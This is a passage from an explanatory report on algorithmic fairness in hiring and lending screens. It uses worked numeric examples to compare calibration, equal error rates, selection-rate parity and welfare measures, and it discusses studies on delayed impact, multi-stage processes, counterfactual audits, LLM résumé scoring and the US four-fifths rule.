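| 5 points | 30% |
| 0 | 37.5% |

The last figure is the error rate of a screen that rejects everyone. These minimums hold for any features and any training method. A real screen often can't reach them, because they don't account for how informative its features are.

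### Approximate fairness

No employer expects exact equality, but allowing small gaps makes the criteria compatible only in limited cases. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) extends their theorem by studying the size of each violation, on the grounds that the harms behind these criteria also vary in degree.

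For a calibrated score, Smola and Smola give an exact relationship. Suppose qualified people in Group A score 0.70 on average and unqualified people score 0.30. These averages fall short of a perfect score by 0.30 each, or 0.60 in total. The relationship is

base-rate gap × total shortfall = 0.25 × *d*₁ + 0.75 × *d*₀,

where *d*₁ is how much lower qualified people score in Group B than in Group A, *d*₀ is the same difference for unqualified people, and the weights come from Group B's base rate. The left side is 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15. Qualified people, unqualified people or both must therefore score at least 15 points lower in Group B.

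The conflict between calibration and balance shrinks if the base rates are closer or if better features improve the predictions. If Group B's base rate were 45%, the forced difference would be 3 points, which many employers would accept. If the base rates stayed at 50% and 25% but Group A's averages were 0.90 and 0.10, the difference would be 5 points.

### Calibrated scores with equal-error decisions

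Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, avoid the conflict by requiring calibration only for the score and equal error rates only for the decisions. They also require the employer to use the same cut-off for everyone.

They prove that a calibrated score can produce a given set of decisions if, in each group, the share of advanced applicants who are qualified is at least the cut-off and the share of rejected applicants who are qualified is below it. The equalised screen meets this condition for an ordinary cut-off of 0.50.

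| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced applicants who are qualified | 400/500 = 80% | 200/350 = 57% |
| Rejected applicants who are qualified | 100/500 = 20% | 50/650 = 8% |

The vendor could use these four percentages as the scores. Each score would be accurate for the people who received it, and an employer that advanced everyone above 50% would have equal error rates without looking at anyone's group. Any cut-off above 20% and up to 57% would have the same result. An employer that considered a false positive twice as bad as a false negative would need a cut-off of 67%, which would reject all of Group B.

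The solution depends on withholding information. Group B's 350 advanced applicants include 140 who advance only under the equalised screen, and each of them has less than a 50% chance of being qualified. The score of 0.57 averages them with 210 stronger applicants, so the employer can't tell which are which. An employer that could see the original scores would have a reason to reject the 140. Reich and Vijaykumar's full method discards less information, because it searches for the most accurate score that still leads to the right decisions, but it can't reveal which applicants fall below the cut-off.

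The two criteria are also weaker than those in the impossibility theorems. Precision still differs between the groups, and so do the average scores of qualified people (0.68 in Group A and 0.47 in Group B). But the result shows that calibrated scores do not inevitably lead to unequal error rates, contrary to a common reading of the COMPAS dispute. Reich and Vijaykumar report that their method removed the error-rate gaps from COMPAS classifications while keeping its scores calibrated.

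### When people respond to the screen

The impossibility theorems assume fixed base rates. But people can train for a job or comply with a tax rule, and whether they do may depend on how an algorithm will treat them. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, use this dependence to make base rates equal across groups.

In their model, each person chooses whether to comply with some requirement, which here means becoming qualified. Compliance has a private cost that varies between people. Being advanced is worth an amount *r*, which they call the stakes. Someone complies if

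cost ≤ *r* × (TPR − FPR),

since TPR − FPR is how much complying improves their chance of being advanced. The designer first equalises the error rates, using randomisation if necessary. It then sets *r* for each group so that the same share of each group complies. With equal base rates and equal error rates, precision is equal too.

Penn and Patty prove that this is always possible if the stakes can differ between groups. Whether one value of *r* can work for both groups depends on how the costs are distributed. In their examples, costs follow a bell curve, and a negative cost means the person would comply anyway.

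| Average cost (standard deviation) in each group | Share complying without incentives | Stakes needed | Share complying afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (1) and 1 (1) | 50% and 16% | Higher for the group with higher costs | 50% in both |
| 0 (2) and 1 (1) | 50% and 16% | Equal and positive | 84% in both |
| 0 (2) and −1 (1) | 50% and 84% | Equal and negative | 16% in both |

When one group's costs are higher throughout, as in the top row, the same decision has to be worth more to that group. For instance, an employer might have to attach a larger bonus to a job offer for Group B. Penn and Patty acknowledge that this moves the unfairness from the decisions to their consequences. The middle row is the attractive case because equal incentives raise both groups to the same level. In the bottom row, equal stakes work only if the system punishes people for complying, so both groups end up worse.

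The result is consistent with the theorems, which already allow for equal base rates. It shows that a designer may be able to influence base rates. That is plausible for skills that people can acquire once they know what the employer wants, but not for a criminal record or a medical condition. The construction in the proof is also a poor model for a real screen, because it advances half of all unqualified people. Penn and Patty offer it only to show that a solution exists.

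### Why no checklist certifies fairness

Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria can justify calling a screen fair, so an employer cannot resolve these conflicts by choosing a few compatible ones. Each criterion compares an average between the groups, such as the share of people above a cut-off, and groups can agree on any finite number of averages while differing in other ways.

Suppose an auditor has the scores of 100 qualified applicants from each group.

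| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 35 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 25 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 35 |

The average score is 0.5 in both groups, and half of each group scores above the cut-off of 0.5, so a screen that used these scores would pass both checks. If the employer later raised the cut-off to 0.7, it would advance 25 people from Group A and 35 from Group B. The auditor could add a check at 0.7, but if the scores were more finely graded, all three checks could still miss some other difference.

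The general proof works by counting equations. Each check gives one equation, and the requirement that each group's shares add up to 100% gives one more, so *m* checks give *m* + 1 equations. If the data fall into at least *m* + 2 categories, some pattern of differences between the groups satisfies every equation. The theorem applies even when base rates are equal, so it doesn't depend on the conflicts described above.

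An important exception is data that can take only a few values, for which a few well-chosen checks are enough. In the table, checks at three cut-offs would establish that the two sets of scores were identical. Likewise, two comparisons are enough to establish that a yes/no screen satisfies equalized odds, if the data are good.

The theorem also sets a very demanding standard of fairness by counting any difference between the groups' data as a possible source of unfairness. Smola and Smola say that whether a difference matters depends on the application. If applicants from one group play more chess, some criterion will detect it, but a warehouse employer has no reason to care. The theorem therefore shows that passing fairness checks can't prove that nothing was missed, but it doesn't show that every screen is unfair or that checks are pointless.

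Satisfying more fairness criteria does reduce the difference between two groups. Smola and Smola measured how much of that difference remained after satisfying the best possible criteria chosen without looking at it. Reducing it to 10% of its original size took two criteria on COMPAS, 12 on an income dataset and 30 on a Californian census dataset. A single criterion designed around the actual difference left almost none of it. An auditor who knows where the groups differ can therefore learn more from one targeted check than from a long standard list.

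### Whether a gap is a sign of unfairness

Equal error rates conflict with so much else that they may not be worth having. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that error-rate gaps are a poor guide to discrimination, because they depend on how risk is spread within each group as well as on how the decision maker treats people.

Suppose the original screen's scores are accurate probabilities, and it advances everyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified, whatever their group. In Group A, 500 people are above this cut-off, with an average chance of 80%, and 500 are below it, with an average of 20%. In Group B, 210 are above it, averaging 71%, and 790 are below it, averaging 13%. This gives the false-negative rates of 20% for Group A and 40% for Group B, although the screen applies the same cut-off to everyone.

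Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. If an employer held one group to a stricter standard, the discrimination would show up at the margin, among applicants who only just pass or fail. Error rates average over everyone, including people far from the cut-off. To equalise its error rates, the employer also has to give up the common standard, advancing people from Group B with a 28% chance of being qualified while rejecting people from Group A with a 45% chance.

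*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) tried to measure this effect on simulated data. Stronger group-fairness constraints raised the degree of infra-marginality in every dataset, by up to about 19%. But the measure closely followed the classifier's error rate, so the result is mostly further evidence that the constraints reduce accuracy. It can't show whether a common standard is fairer.

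The philosopher Brian Hedden makes the objection more general in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin with a known bias, and a predictor that predicts heads whenever a coin's chance of heads is above 50%. Suppose half the coins in one room have an 80% chance of heads and half have a 20% chance, while in the other room the chances are 60% and 40%. The base rate of heads is 50% in both rooms, yet the predictor misses 20% of the heads in the first room and 40% in the second. Precision also differs, at 80% and 60%. The predictor uses all the relevant information and ignores the rooms, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone. Hedden concludes that, of the usual statistical criteria, only calibration within groups could be necessary for fairness. Robert Long similarly argues that equal false positive rates are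 morally irrelevant.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends using error rates to measure fairness in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that precision and calibration concern what we should believe about people, whereas fairness concerns how we should treat them. Any decision rule trades off wrongly rejecting people against wrongly accepting them. If that balance differs between groups, there is reason to suspect unfairness, but the difference doesn't prove it.

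Hardt and colleagues defend equal error rates because they shift the burden of uncertainty from applicants to the employer. An applicant's 13% chance of being qualified depends partly on which features the employer chose to collect. The screen rejects 100 qualified people in Group B because its features don't distinguish them from others. An employer aiming only for profit may not find it worthwhile to learn how to assess a small group. Equal opportunity requires it to advance more people from a group it assesses badly, which lowers its profit and gives it a reason to assess that group better. The incentive is stronger under equalized odds, where the worst-assessed group limits accuracy for everyone.

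They also point out that an accurate score can be more closely related to group membership than the true outcome is. In the running example, the share of people who are qualified differs by 25 percentage points between the groups, but uncertainty widens the difference to 29 points in the share the original screen advances.

This defence is convincing where an employer could collect better information, but weaker where no one could, because the incentive then achieves nothing and the employer still applies different standards. The coin example shows that a gap doesn't prove unfairness, but Hardt and colleagues never claimed that it did. They present their criteria as a way to find problems that need investigation, and say that meeting the criteria doesn't prove a system fair either.

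### Two cases with identical data

Such an investigation needs more than scores, groups and outcomes. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical cases that are easy to adapt to hiring.

In the first case, the employer has a work-sample result, which depends on whether the applicant is qualified and is otherwise unrelated to their group. The employer also knows which language the applicant speaks at home. Language reveals the applicant's group but gives no other information about their ability. Since one group has a higher base rate of qualified applicants, the most accurate score adds points for that group's language, which is profiling. The score that satisfies equalized odds uses only the work sample.

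In the second case, the employer knows how much relevant training each applicant has had. Training directly affects whether someone is qualified, and one group has had less of it. The most accurate score uses training alone, which doesn't seem discriminatory. But that score fails equalized odds, and correcting it requires adding points for members of the group with less training.

Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that both situations produce identical data. They code the groups as +1 and −1, and the chance of being qualified is 1/(1 + e^(−2*R*)), where *R* is the most accurate score. The table shows one applicant from each group.

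| | Applicant from group +1 | Applicant from group −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Language case: work sample + group | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
| Training case: amount of training | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Chance of being qualified, in either case | 95% | 27% |
| Score that satisfies equalized odds | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the language case, the applicants did equally well on the only test of their ability, but the most accurate score rates them differently because of their group. The equalized-odds score removes this profiling. In the training case, the applicants differ in preparation, and the equalized-odds score compensates one of them for belonging to a group that has had less training. Hardt and colleagues call this a form of affirmative action.

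Any test that uses only scores, groups and outcomes must give the same result in both cases. The most accurate score fails equalized odds in both, and it passes a test of whether scores mean the same thing in each group in both. Anyone who thinks the score is unfair in the language case but fair in the training case will therefore find every such test wrong in one of them. Even the full set of features is not enough, because the training figure could equal the work-sample result plus the group code in the same dataset. An investigator needs to know what the features measure and why they predict job performance to tell the cases apart.

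## Sharing out a limited number of places

The equalised screen closed both error-rate gaps without taking a place from anyone in Group A, because the employer could advance 850 people instead of 710. An employer with only 710 interview slots would have to take each extra place for Group B from Group A.

When the employer takes the top 710 applicants by score, only the order of the scores near the cut-off matters. Swapping the applicants ranked 705th and 715th changes who gets a place, but swapping those ranked 40th and 60th does not, and neither does adding 0.1 to every score.

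The relative weight given to the two kinds of error also stops mattering. There are 750 qualified applicants for 710 places, so even a perfect screen would reject 40 of them. Each unqualified person selected takes a place from a qualified one, so reducing false positives always reduces false negatives too.

Decision-level equity is about who receives the places and what they gain, rather than how often a screen's predictions are wrong. It can mean that each group gets a fair share of the places, that the decisions do each group enough good, or that comparable individuals get the same treatment. A screen that does well in one sense can do badly in another.

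### Three ways to fill 710 places

To compare selection rules, suppose every applicant takes a test. In both groups, qualified applicants' results follow one bell curve and unqualified applicants' results follow another of the same width, with averages 1.68 standard deviations apart. A cut-off halfway between the averages gives the same 20% error rates as the equalised screen.

| | Common cut-off | Equal error rates | Equal selection rates |
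|---|---|---|---|
| Places for Group A | 509 | 428 | 355 |
| Places for Group B | 201 | 282 | 355 |
| Group B's selection rate ÷ Group A's | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Qualified people advanced | 551 | 540 | 513 |
| False-negative rates (A, B) | 19%, 41% | 28%, 28% | 38%, 20% |
| Lowest chance of being qualified among those advanced (A, B) | 49%, 49% | 61%, 34% | 71%, 24% |

The common cut-off advances everyone with at least a 49% chance of being qualified. It advances the largest number of qualified people, and its results are close to those of the original screen, which advanced 550 qualified people and had a selection-rate ratio of 0.42.

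Equalising the error rates moves 81 places from Group A to Group B and selects 11 fewer qualified people. Equalising the selection rates moves another 73 places and loses 27 more qualified people. The later moves lose more because the people who swap places differ more in their chance of being qualified. At first, someone with a 49% chance replaces someone with almost the same chance, but by the end, someone with a 24% chance replaces someone with a 71% chance.

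"The same standard for everyone" could describe either of the first two rules. The common cut-off requires the same minimum chance of being qualified. That chance depends on group as well as test result because Group B has a lower base rate, so a Group B applicant needs a test result about 0.65 standard deviations higher than a Group A applicant. Requiring the same minimum test result from everyone produces equal error rates instead.

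Thorndike's rule from 1971, which shares out places in proportion to the number of qualified people in each group, falls between the two. It would give Group A 473 places and Group B 237, and advance 549 qualified people, two fewer than the common cut-off would.

How much a more equal split reduces the number of qualified people advanced also depends on how scarce the places are. With 100 places instead of 710, the common cut-off would give Group B only 14. Equal selection rates would give it 50, and the number of qualified people advanced would fall only from 98 to 96, because both groups have enough strong applicants to fill the places. This result assumes the bell curves fit the very highest scores, which an employer would need to check.

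Corbett-Davies and Goel argue for a common standard of risk, which supports the common cut-off. Equal error rates fit better with the argument by Hardt and colleagues that employers should bear the burden of uncertainty.

The usual argument for equal selection rates is that the labels or base rates are themselves products of unfairness. Another argument is based on long-term effects. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, cite a model of the labour market in which requiring equal selection rates for temporary jobs eventually leads to an equitable outcome in permanent ones. An employer who believes that early jobs help people become qualified therefore has a reason to accept a loss of 38 qualified people now.

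### Measuring the gap in places

Auditors often test a model by comparing the groups' average scores, which may reveal little about who gets the places. Suppose four people from each group compete for three places:

- Group A: 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.10
- Group B: 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.19

Both groups average 0.76, but Group A takes all three places because its top scores are higher. Its one very low score pulls its average down to the other group's.

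Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested how well such measures predict actual gaps in who is selected. They had ten language models from 2023 and 2024, including versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, score candidates for two tasks. They then simulated many rounds of selecting the top scorers.

The résumé-screening task used four real job listings. GPT-3.5 wrote six résumés for each, with high, medium or low chances of success. Names added to the résumés suggested one of eight combinations of sex and race. Each pool had one candidate from each combination, competing for one or two places. In the essay-grading task, the models rated English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten countries.

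They compared four measures of bias. One was the difference in average scores. Two others, earth mover's distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence, measure how much the groups' whole score distributions differ. The fourth, rank-biserial correlation, depends only on the order of the scores. Among all pairs with one member from each group, it is the share that one group wins minus the share it loses. In the example above, Group A wins 12 of the 16 pairs and loses four, so the correlation is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.

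The table shows how closely each measure was correlated with the actual gaps, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Measure | Résumés: selection-rate gap | Résumés: true-positive gap | Essays: selection-rate gap | Essays: true-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
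| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

For résumés, the average score gap was almost useless for choosing the fairest model. An auditor who relied on it would often have picked one of the more biased ones. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the tasks differed because of how their scores were distributed. Most résumé scores were bunched near the top, and a few extremely low ones distorted the averages. Essay scores were spread more evenly, so their averages were a better guide.

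The rank-based measure could be expected to do well here because each résumé pool had one candidate per group, so winning most pairs was nearly the same as winning a place. In a large pool with few places, the measure can fail because it gives pairs far below the cut-off the same weight as pairs near it. If Group A's four candidates ranked first, second, seventh and eighth, and Group B's ranked third to sixth, the rank-biserial correlation would be zero, but if there were two places, Group A would take both. An employer that knows how many places it has should simulate the selection and count each group's places.

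The exact correlations may not hold for current models, which are far more capable. But the problem comes from arithmetic, so it can affect any model whose scores are bunched together.

### What a place is worth

Counting places treats each one as equally valuable to whoever receives it. That is reasonable for an interview, but not for a job that people leave secure work to take.

In 2023, Baumann and colleagues proposed assigning a gain or loss to each of the four combinations of decision and true outcome, from the point of view of the person concerned, and averaging it over each group. Wilms and Heitz adopt this method. Several familiar measures are special cases. If everyone who advances gains 1 and everyone else gets zero, the average over a whole group is its selection rate, and the average over its unqualified members is its false-positive rate. Using the selection rate or the error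 rates therefore means counting a place as equally good for someone who will fail and someone who will succeed. Precision is the average over those who advance when every qualified person gets 1 and everyone else gets zero.

Suppose a qualified person who advances gains 1 and a rejected person gains 0. The table gives the total benefit to Groups A and B, in that order, under three assumptions about what happens to unqualified people who advance.

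| Effect on an unqualified person who advances | Common cut-off | Equal error rates | Equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 404, 147 | 360, 180 | 312, 201 |
| Loses 0.5 | 352, 120 | 326, 129 | 291, 124 |
| Loses 1 | 299, 93 | 292, 78 | 269, 47 |

Group B does best under equal selection rates if failure does no harm, under equal error rates if failure does half as much harm as success does good, and under the common cut-off if the harm and the good are equal. In the last case, the other two rules make both groups worse off.

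In the middle row, the employer's choice depends on how it compares the groups' benefits. An employer that minimised the difference between them would choose equal selection rates, while one that maximised the worse-off group's benefit would choose equal error rates, which are better for both groups.

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, prove a similar result without assuming that any positive decision does harm. They define a group's welfare as the share of its members who receive a positive decision. They train a linear classifier under Zafar and colleagues' covariance limit and gradually tighten the limit. The classifier's loss never falls as the limit tightens. Often nobody's decision changes, so the decision maker accepts a higher loss for a classifier that looks fairer but helps no one. In other cases, the tighter limit leaves one or both groups with fewer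 positive decisions. On a standard income dataset, each group's welfare rose and fell irregularly as the limit changed. Hu and Chen conclude that always preferring the classifier with the smaller gap violates the Pareto principle, which rejects any option that is worse for everyone.

Hu and Chen's result depends on the number of positive decisions being free to change. If exactly 710 people advance and every place is worth the same, one group can lose places only if the other gains them. With the total still fixed, both groups can be worse off only if places go to people who benefit less from them, as in the bottom row of the table. The covariance limit is an unreliable measure of the gap in decisions, which may explain some of the irregular changes. Hu and Chen say their result extends to other limits of this kind, but the result does not show that reducing a gap usually makes people worse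 off.

They also show how to infer the weight that a set of decisions implicitly gives to each person's welfare. The same reasoning applies to the 710 places, assuming that only qualified people benefit from one. Under equal error rates, the last person advanced has a 61% chance of being qualified in Group A and a 34% chance in Group B. This allocation is best only if a success in Group B is worth about 1.8 times as much as one in Group A (0.61/0.34). For equal selection rates, the figure is 2.9. An employer may have good reasons for such weights, and stating them makes them easier to discuss.

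### Effects that come later

Some decisions also change people's future prospects. A borrower who repays a loan builds a better credit record, while one who defaults damages it. Liu and colleagues model one round of lending in which the expected change in a borrower's credit score is

*c*₊ × (chance of repaying) + *c*₋ × (chance of defaulting),

where *c*₊ is the gain from repaying and *c*₋, a negative number, is the effect of defaulting. Adding this up over everyone who gets a loan gives the change in the group's average score. People without loans are assumed to stay where they are.

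As the bank lends to more of a group, starting with its best borrowers, the group's average score first rises, then falls. Liu and colleagues call lending "active harm" if it leaves the average lower than before. They call it "relative harm" if the group still gains, but less than it would from a bank that only maximised profit.

The bottom row of the benefit table gives three points on such a curve for Group B. The total is 93 when the employer advances 20% of the group, 78 at 28% and 47 at 36%. It would reach zero at about 44%. Equal error rates and equal selection rates therefore cause relative harm in this case, but not active harm.

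When a bank's loss from a default, relative to its gain from a repayment, is greater than the borrower's, maximising profit never causes active harm, because the bank stops lending before borrowers start to lose on average. Fairness rules can make it lend past that point. Requiring equal selection rates is most dangerous when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then keeps the larger group's lending rate almost unchanged and raises the smaller group's rate to match, which includes lending to people who are likely to default.

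Equal opportunity can cause the same harm. It can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if the profit-maximising bank already lends to a larger share of that group's good borrowers than of the other group's. Liu and colleagues found cases where equal opportunity helps the disadvantaged group and equal selection rates harm it, and cases where the reverse is true. If the two groups' score distributions differ only in that one is lower throughout, equal opportunity is usually safer because it leads to fewer loans to the lower-scoring group than equal selection rates do.

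Simulations with the credit scores that Hardt and colleagues used agreed with these predictions. But the changes in credit scores were assumed, not measured in real borrowers, so the simulations can't show how often fairness rules do harm. There is also a reason to expect less harm in practice. If the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, it lends that group too little, and a rule that makes it lend more is more likely to help.

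The top row of the benefit table is the most realistic for a screen that only decides who gets an interview, because failure takes only an afternoon of the applicant's time. The lower rows are closer to loans, or to jobs that people give up something to take.

A decision maker that can predict these effects can optimize for them directly. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the rule that most improves the disadvantaged group's average score while keeping the bank's loss of profit within a limit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) uses limits on later effects as training constraints and searches for the most accurate model that meets them.

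Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, give each person one score for expected profit and another for expected welfare, and combine them as

(1 − α) × profit score + α × welfare score.

If places are unlimited, the decision maker selects everyone whose total is above zero, and if there are 710 places, it selects the people with the 710 highest totals. Rolf and colleagues show that many rules for maximising profit under a fairness constraint are equivalent to some choice of these scores, so a fairness constraint can be read as a claim about who benefits most. On data for about 40,000 YouTube videos, giving some weight to quality substantially raised the average quality of recommendations, with almost no loss of engagement. The welfare score is hard to get right, and if it is wrong, the loss can be as large as α times its average error,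 plus a similar term for the profit score.

### Several stages

Most applicants who pass a screen still face an interview, and the whole process can be unfair even if each stage is fair. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, prove this for many definitions of fairness that compare groups, and for some others.

Suppose the employer uses the screen with equal error rates, which passes 72% of the qualified applicants in each group (360 of 500 in Group A and 180 of 250 in Group B). An auditor tests the interview separately and finds that it would pass 75% of all qualified applicants in each group, so both stages satisfy equal opportunity. In Group A, however, the screen and the interview measure similar strengths, so 90% of the qualified people who pass the screen also pass the interview. In Group B the results of the two stages are unrelated, so only 75% do. The employer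 ends up with 324 qualified people from Group A and 135 from Group B. The overall false-negative rates are 35% and 46%, a gap that testing each stage separately would not reveal.

Dwork and Ilvento also show that steps which look unfair on their own can combine into a fair process. For example, an interview that favours Group B could offset a screen that favours Group A. An employer that corrected only the interview would then make the final result less fair.

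When a person chooses from an algorithm's shortlist, the final result depends on how they use it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examines this at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact about 23 people per vacancy. Since 2023, an algorithm has first shown them 100 suggested candidates, which they can use or ignore. The search results hide names, photographs and gender. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months, inferring gender from first names where candidates had not stated it.

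| Who chose the candidates | Women's selection rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|
| The algorithm alone (its top suggestions) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who ignored the suggestions | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the suggestions first | 0.85 |
| — those they took from the suggestions | 0.79 |
| — those they then found themselves | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the algorithm together produce fairer lists than either alone. The evidence that recruiters correct the algorithm is fairly good. For the vacancies where recruiters looked at the algorithm's suggestions, its top picks had a ratio of 0.71, while the people the recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.85.

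The evidence that seeing the suggestions makes recruiters fairer is much weaker. Recruiters chose whether to look at them for each vacancy, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill, so differences between the vacancies may explain the difference between 0.81 and 0.85. The paper also reports that difference as 0.063 in its significance test, although its averages differ by 0.041.

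The ratios compare women and men across all available CVs, including those that didn't suit the vacancy. They measure shares of places and can't show whether recruiters overlooked more qualified women than qualified men. Jobindex also doesn't know who was eventually hired. Still, an audit of the algorithm alone would have overstated the gap among the people recruiters contacted.

### Comparable individuals

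A fair split between groups does not help a particular applicant who loses a place because of their sex or race. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes checking decisions one at a time. The auditor takes an applicant's record, changes the protected attributes and their close proxies to the advantaged group's values, and runs the model again. If a rejection becomes an acceptance, the auditor flags the original decision for human review.

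Barach trained a model on income data, using sex, race and age as inputs, and treated a prediction of high income as a positive decision. Fewer than 1% of decisions were rejections that would have been reversed. Reviewing the 5% of decisions whose scores changed most found 55% of these rejections, while reviewing the same number of people from disadvantaged groups found 6%.

This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the same calculation defines a wrongful rejection and ranks the cases for review. The results also don't quite fit the procedure described. Changing everyone's details to those of the advantaged group should rarely lower a score, but it lowered men's scores by 7.5 points on average.

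More basically, the audit detects only the influence of the attributes it changes. Reversing every flagged decision raised the ratio of women's selection rate to men's from 0.08 to 0.45, still far from equality, because education and working hours also differed between the sexes. Barach acknowledges this and recommends the method for finding cases to review, not for correcting them automatically. A model that never used sex or race directly could pass with no flags and still have a large gap.

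Because the number of places is fixed, if the employer raised everyone's score in Group B, the cut-off for the top 710 would rise too, and some people whose rejections looked reversible would still miss out. Anyone who gained a place would displace someone who had done nothing wrong.

Rejected applicants can also differ in how much they would have to change to succeed next time. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, define an applicant's effort as the lowest-cost set of realistic changes that would turn a rejection into an approval. One applicant might need another $200 of income and another might need $400. For a logistic model in which every feature is equally easy to change, the effort is

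(cut-off − applicant's score) ÷ length of the model's weight vector,

with the score and cut-off measured before the model converts them to probabilities. The effort gap is the difference between the groups' averages among rejected applicants, and a lender can add it to the training objective like any other fairness loss. A second version allows for knock-on effects, such as a rise in income that also improves a debt ratio.

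On mortgage data, rejected women needed more effort than rejected men even when the model met standard fairness criteria. The simpler penalty cut the gap by more than half with modest changes in predictive performance. The version that includes knock-on effects cut it by over 90%, but reduced accuracy and returns more.

In the running example, everyone needs the same test result under equal error rates, but an effort gap still arises. The average rejected applicant falls short by 1.17 standard deviations in Group A and 1.28 in Group B. Among qualified applicants who are rejected, the average shortfall is 0.62 in both groups. The overall averages differ only because more of Group B's rejected applicants are unqualified. Fang and colleagues accept that an effort gap isn't in itself evidence of unfair treatment. They recommend treating it as a reason to ask whether the lender could reduce the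 burden without weakening its assessment of risk.

They also argue that corrections after training can't reduce the gap because these leave the model's boundary unchanged. That is true of random reversals, but group-specific cut-offs move the boundary and so change how far each rejected applicant is from approval.

Effort is a more natural measure for loans than for jobs, because a lender can approve everyone who improves enough. An employer with 710 places can tell a rejected applicant what score would have been enough this time, but if all the rejected applicants reached that score, the cut-off would rise and most of them would be rejected again.

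## What employment law and audits measure

US regulators have traditionally started by comparing selection rates, so an employer that equalises its error rates can still fail their first test. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a hiring practice can be unlawful even if nobody meant to discriminate. This is called disparate impact, and it applies when the practice disproportionately excludes one group and the employer can't justify it. Treating an applicant differently because of their group is disparate treatment. An employer that leaves a gap in selection rates therefore risks a disparate impact claim, but using applicants' groups to close the gap risks a disparate treatment claim.

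### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate and treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of disparate impact. A committee advising California's fair employment commission devised it in 1971, and federal agencies adopted it in their Uniform Guidelines in 1978. The last row of the table uses the bell-curve test results from the previous section.

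| Screen | Selection rates (A, B) | Ratio | False-negative rates (A, B) | False-positive rates (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50%, 21% | 0.42 | 20%, 40% | 20%, 8% |
| Equalised | 50%, 35% | 0.70 | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% |
| No mistakes | 50%, 25% | 0.50 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Group B raised until the screen passes | 50%, 40% | 0.80 | 20%, 16% | 20%, 25% |

The original and equalised screens both fail. A perfect screen also fails, with a lower ratio than the equalised one because it advances no unqualified people from Group B. If the employer leaves Group A's cut-off alone, it can pass only by lowering Group B's until the error rates differ again, this time in Group B's favour.

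A screen with equal error rates across groups can pass the four-fifths rule if it advances enough applicants. With base rates of 50% and 25%, the ratio of selection rates reaches 0.80 when the false-positive rate is at least three sevenths of the true-positive rate. In the bell-curve example, the employer would have to advance about 1,185 people instead of 850, including 40% of all unqualified applicants.

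The rule is also easier to pass when most people advance. Selection rates of 99% and 80% pass with a ratio of 0.81, even though the screen rejects one group 20 times as often as the other. The ratio also doesn't account for sample size. An employer that advances five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from another has a ratio of 0.60, which could easily be chance. Courts therefore often consider statistical significance too, and usually treat a gap of more than two or three standard errors as significant. The gap in selection rates is about 14 standard errors for the original screen and about 7 for the equalised one.

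In the pymetrics data, the ratio of Black to White applicants' selection rates was 0.90. This passes the four-fifths rule, but it is an average over many positions, and the rule applies to each job separately.

### Justifying a gap

A low ratio is only the start of a disparate-impact case. As *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) describes, the burden of proof then moves to the employer, which can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparity.

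Error rates can help show that a screen is job-related. The original screen advances qualified people four times as often as unqualified ones in Group A and 7.5 times as often in Group B, so its decisions are clearly related to job performance. The Uniform Guidelines also describe a test as unfair if one group scores lower without a matching difference in job performance. That comparison is closer to those in this literature and needs the same outcome data, which employers often lack for rejected applicants.

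The accuracy frontier can help show that a better alternative exists. In the earlier trade-off table, advancing 40 more people from Group B added only four mistakes and would raise the selection ratio from 0.42 to 0.50. However, that alternative lowers the cut-off for Group B alone, which US law does not allow for most protected traits. A frontier that assumes separate cut-offs therefore overstates how much of a gap an employer could lawfully remove. The applicants would need to compare the employer's screen with rules that treat everyone alike, such as one that uses different features.

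The work-sample test discussed earlier would be a lawful alternative. An employer who adopted it would make fewer mistakes and close the false-negative gap, but Group B's selection rate would rise only to 26%. The selection-rate ratio would be 0.52, still far below the four-fifths threshold.

### The ban on group-specific cut-offs

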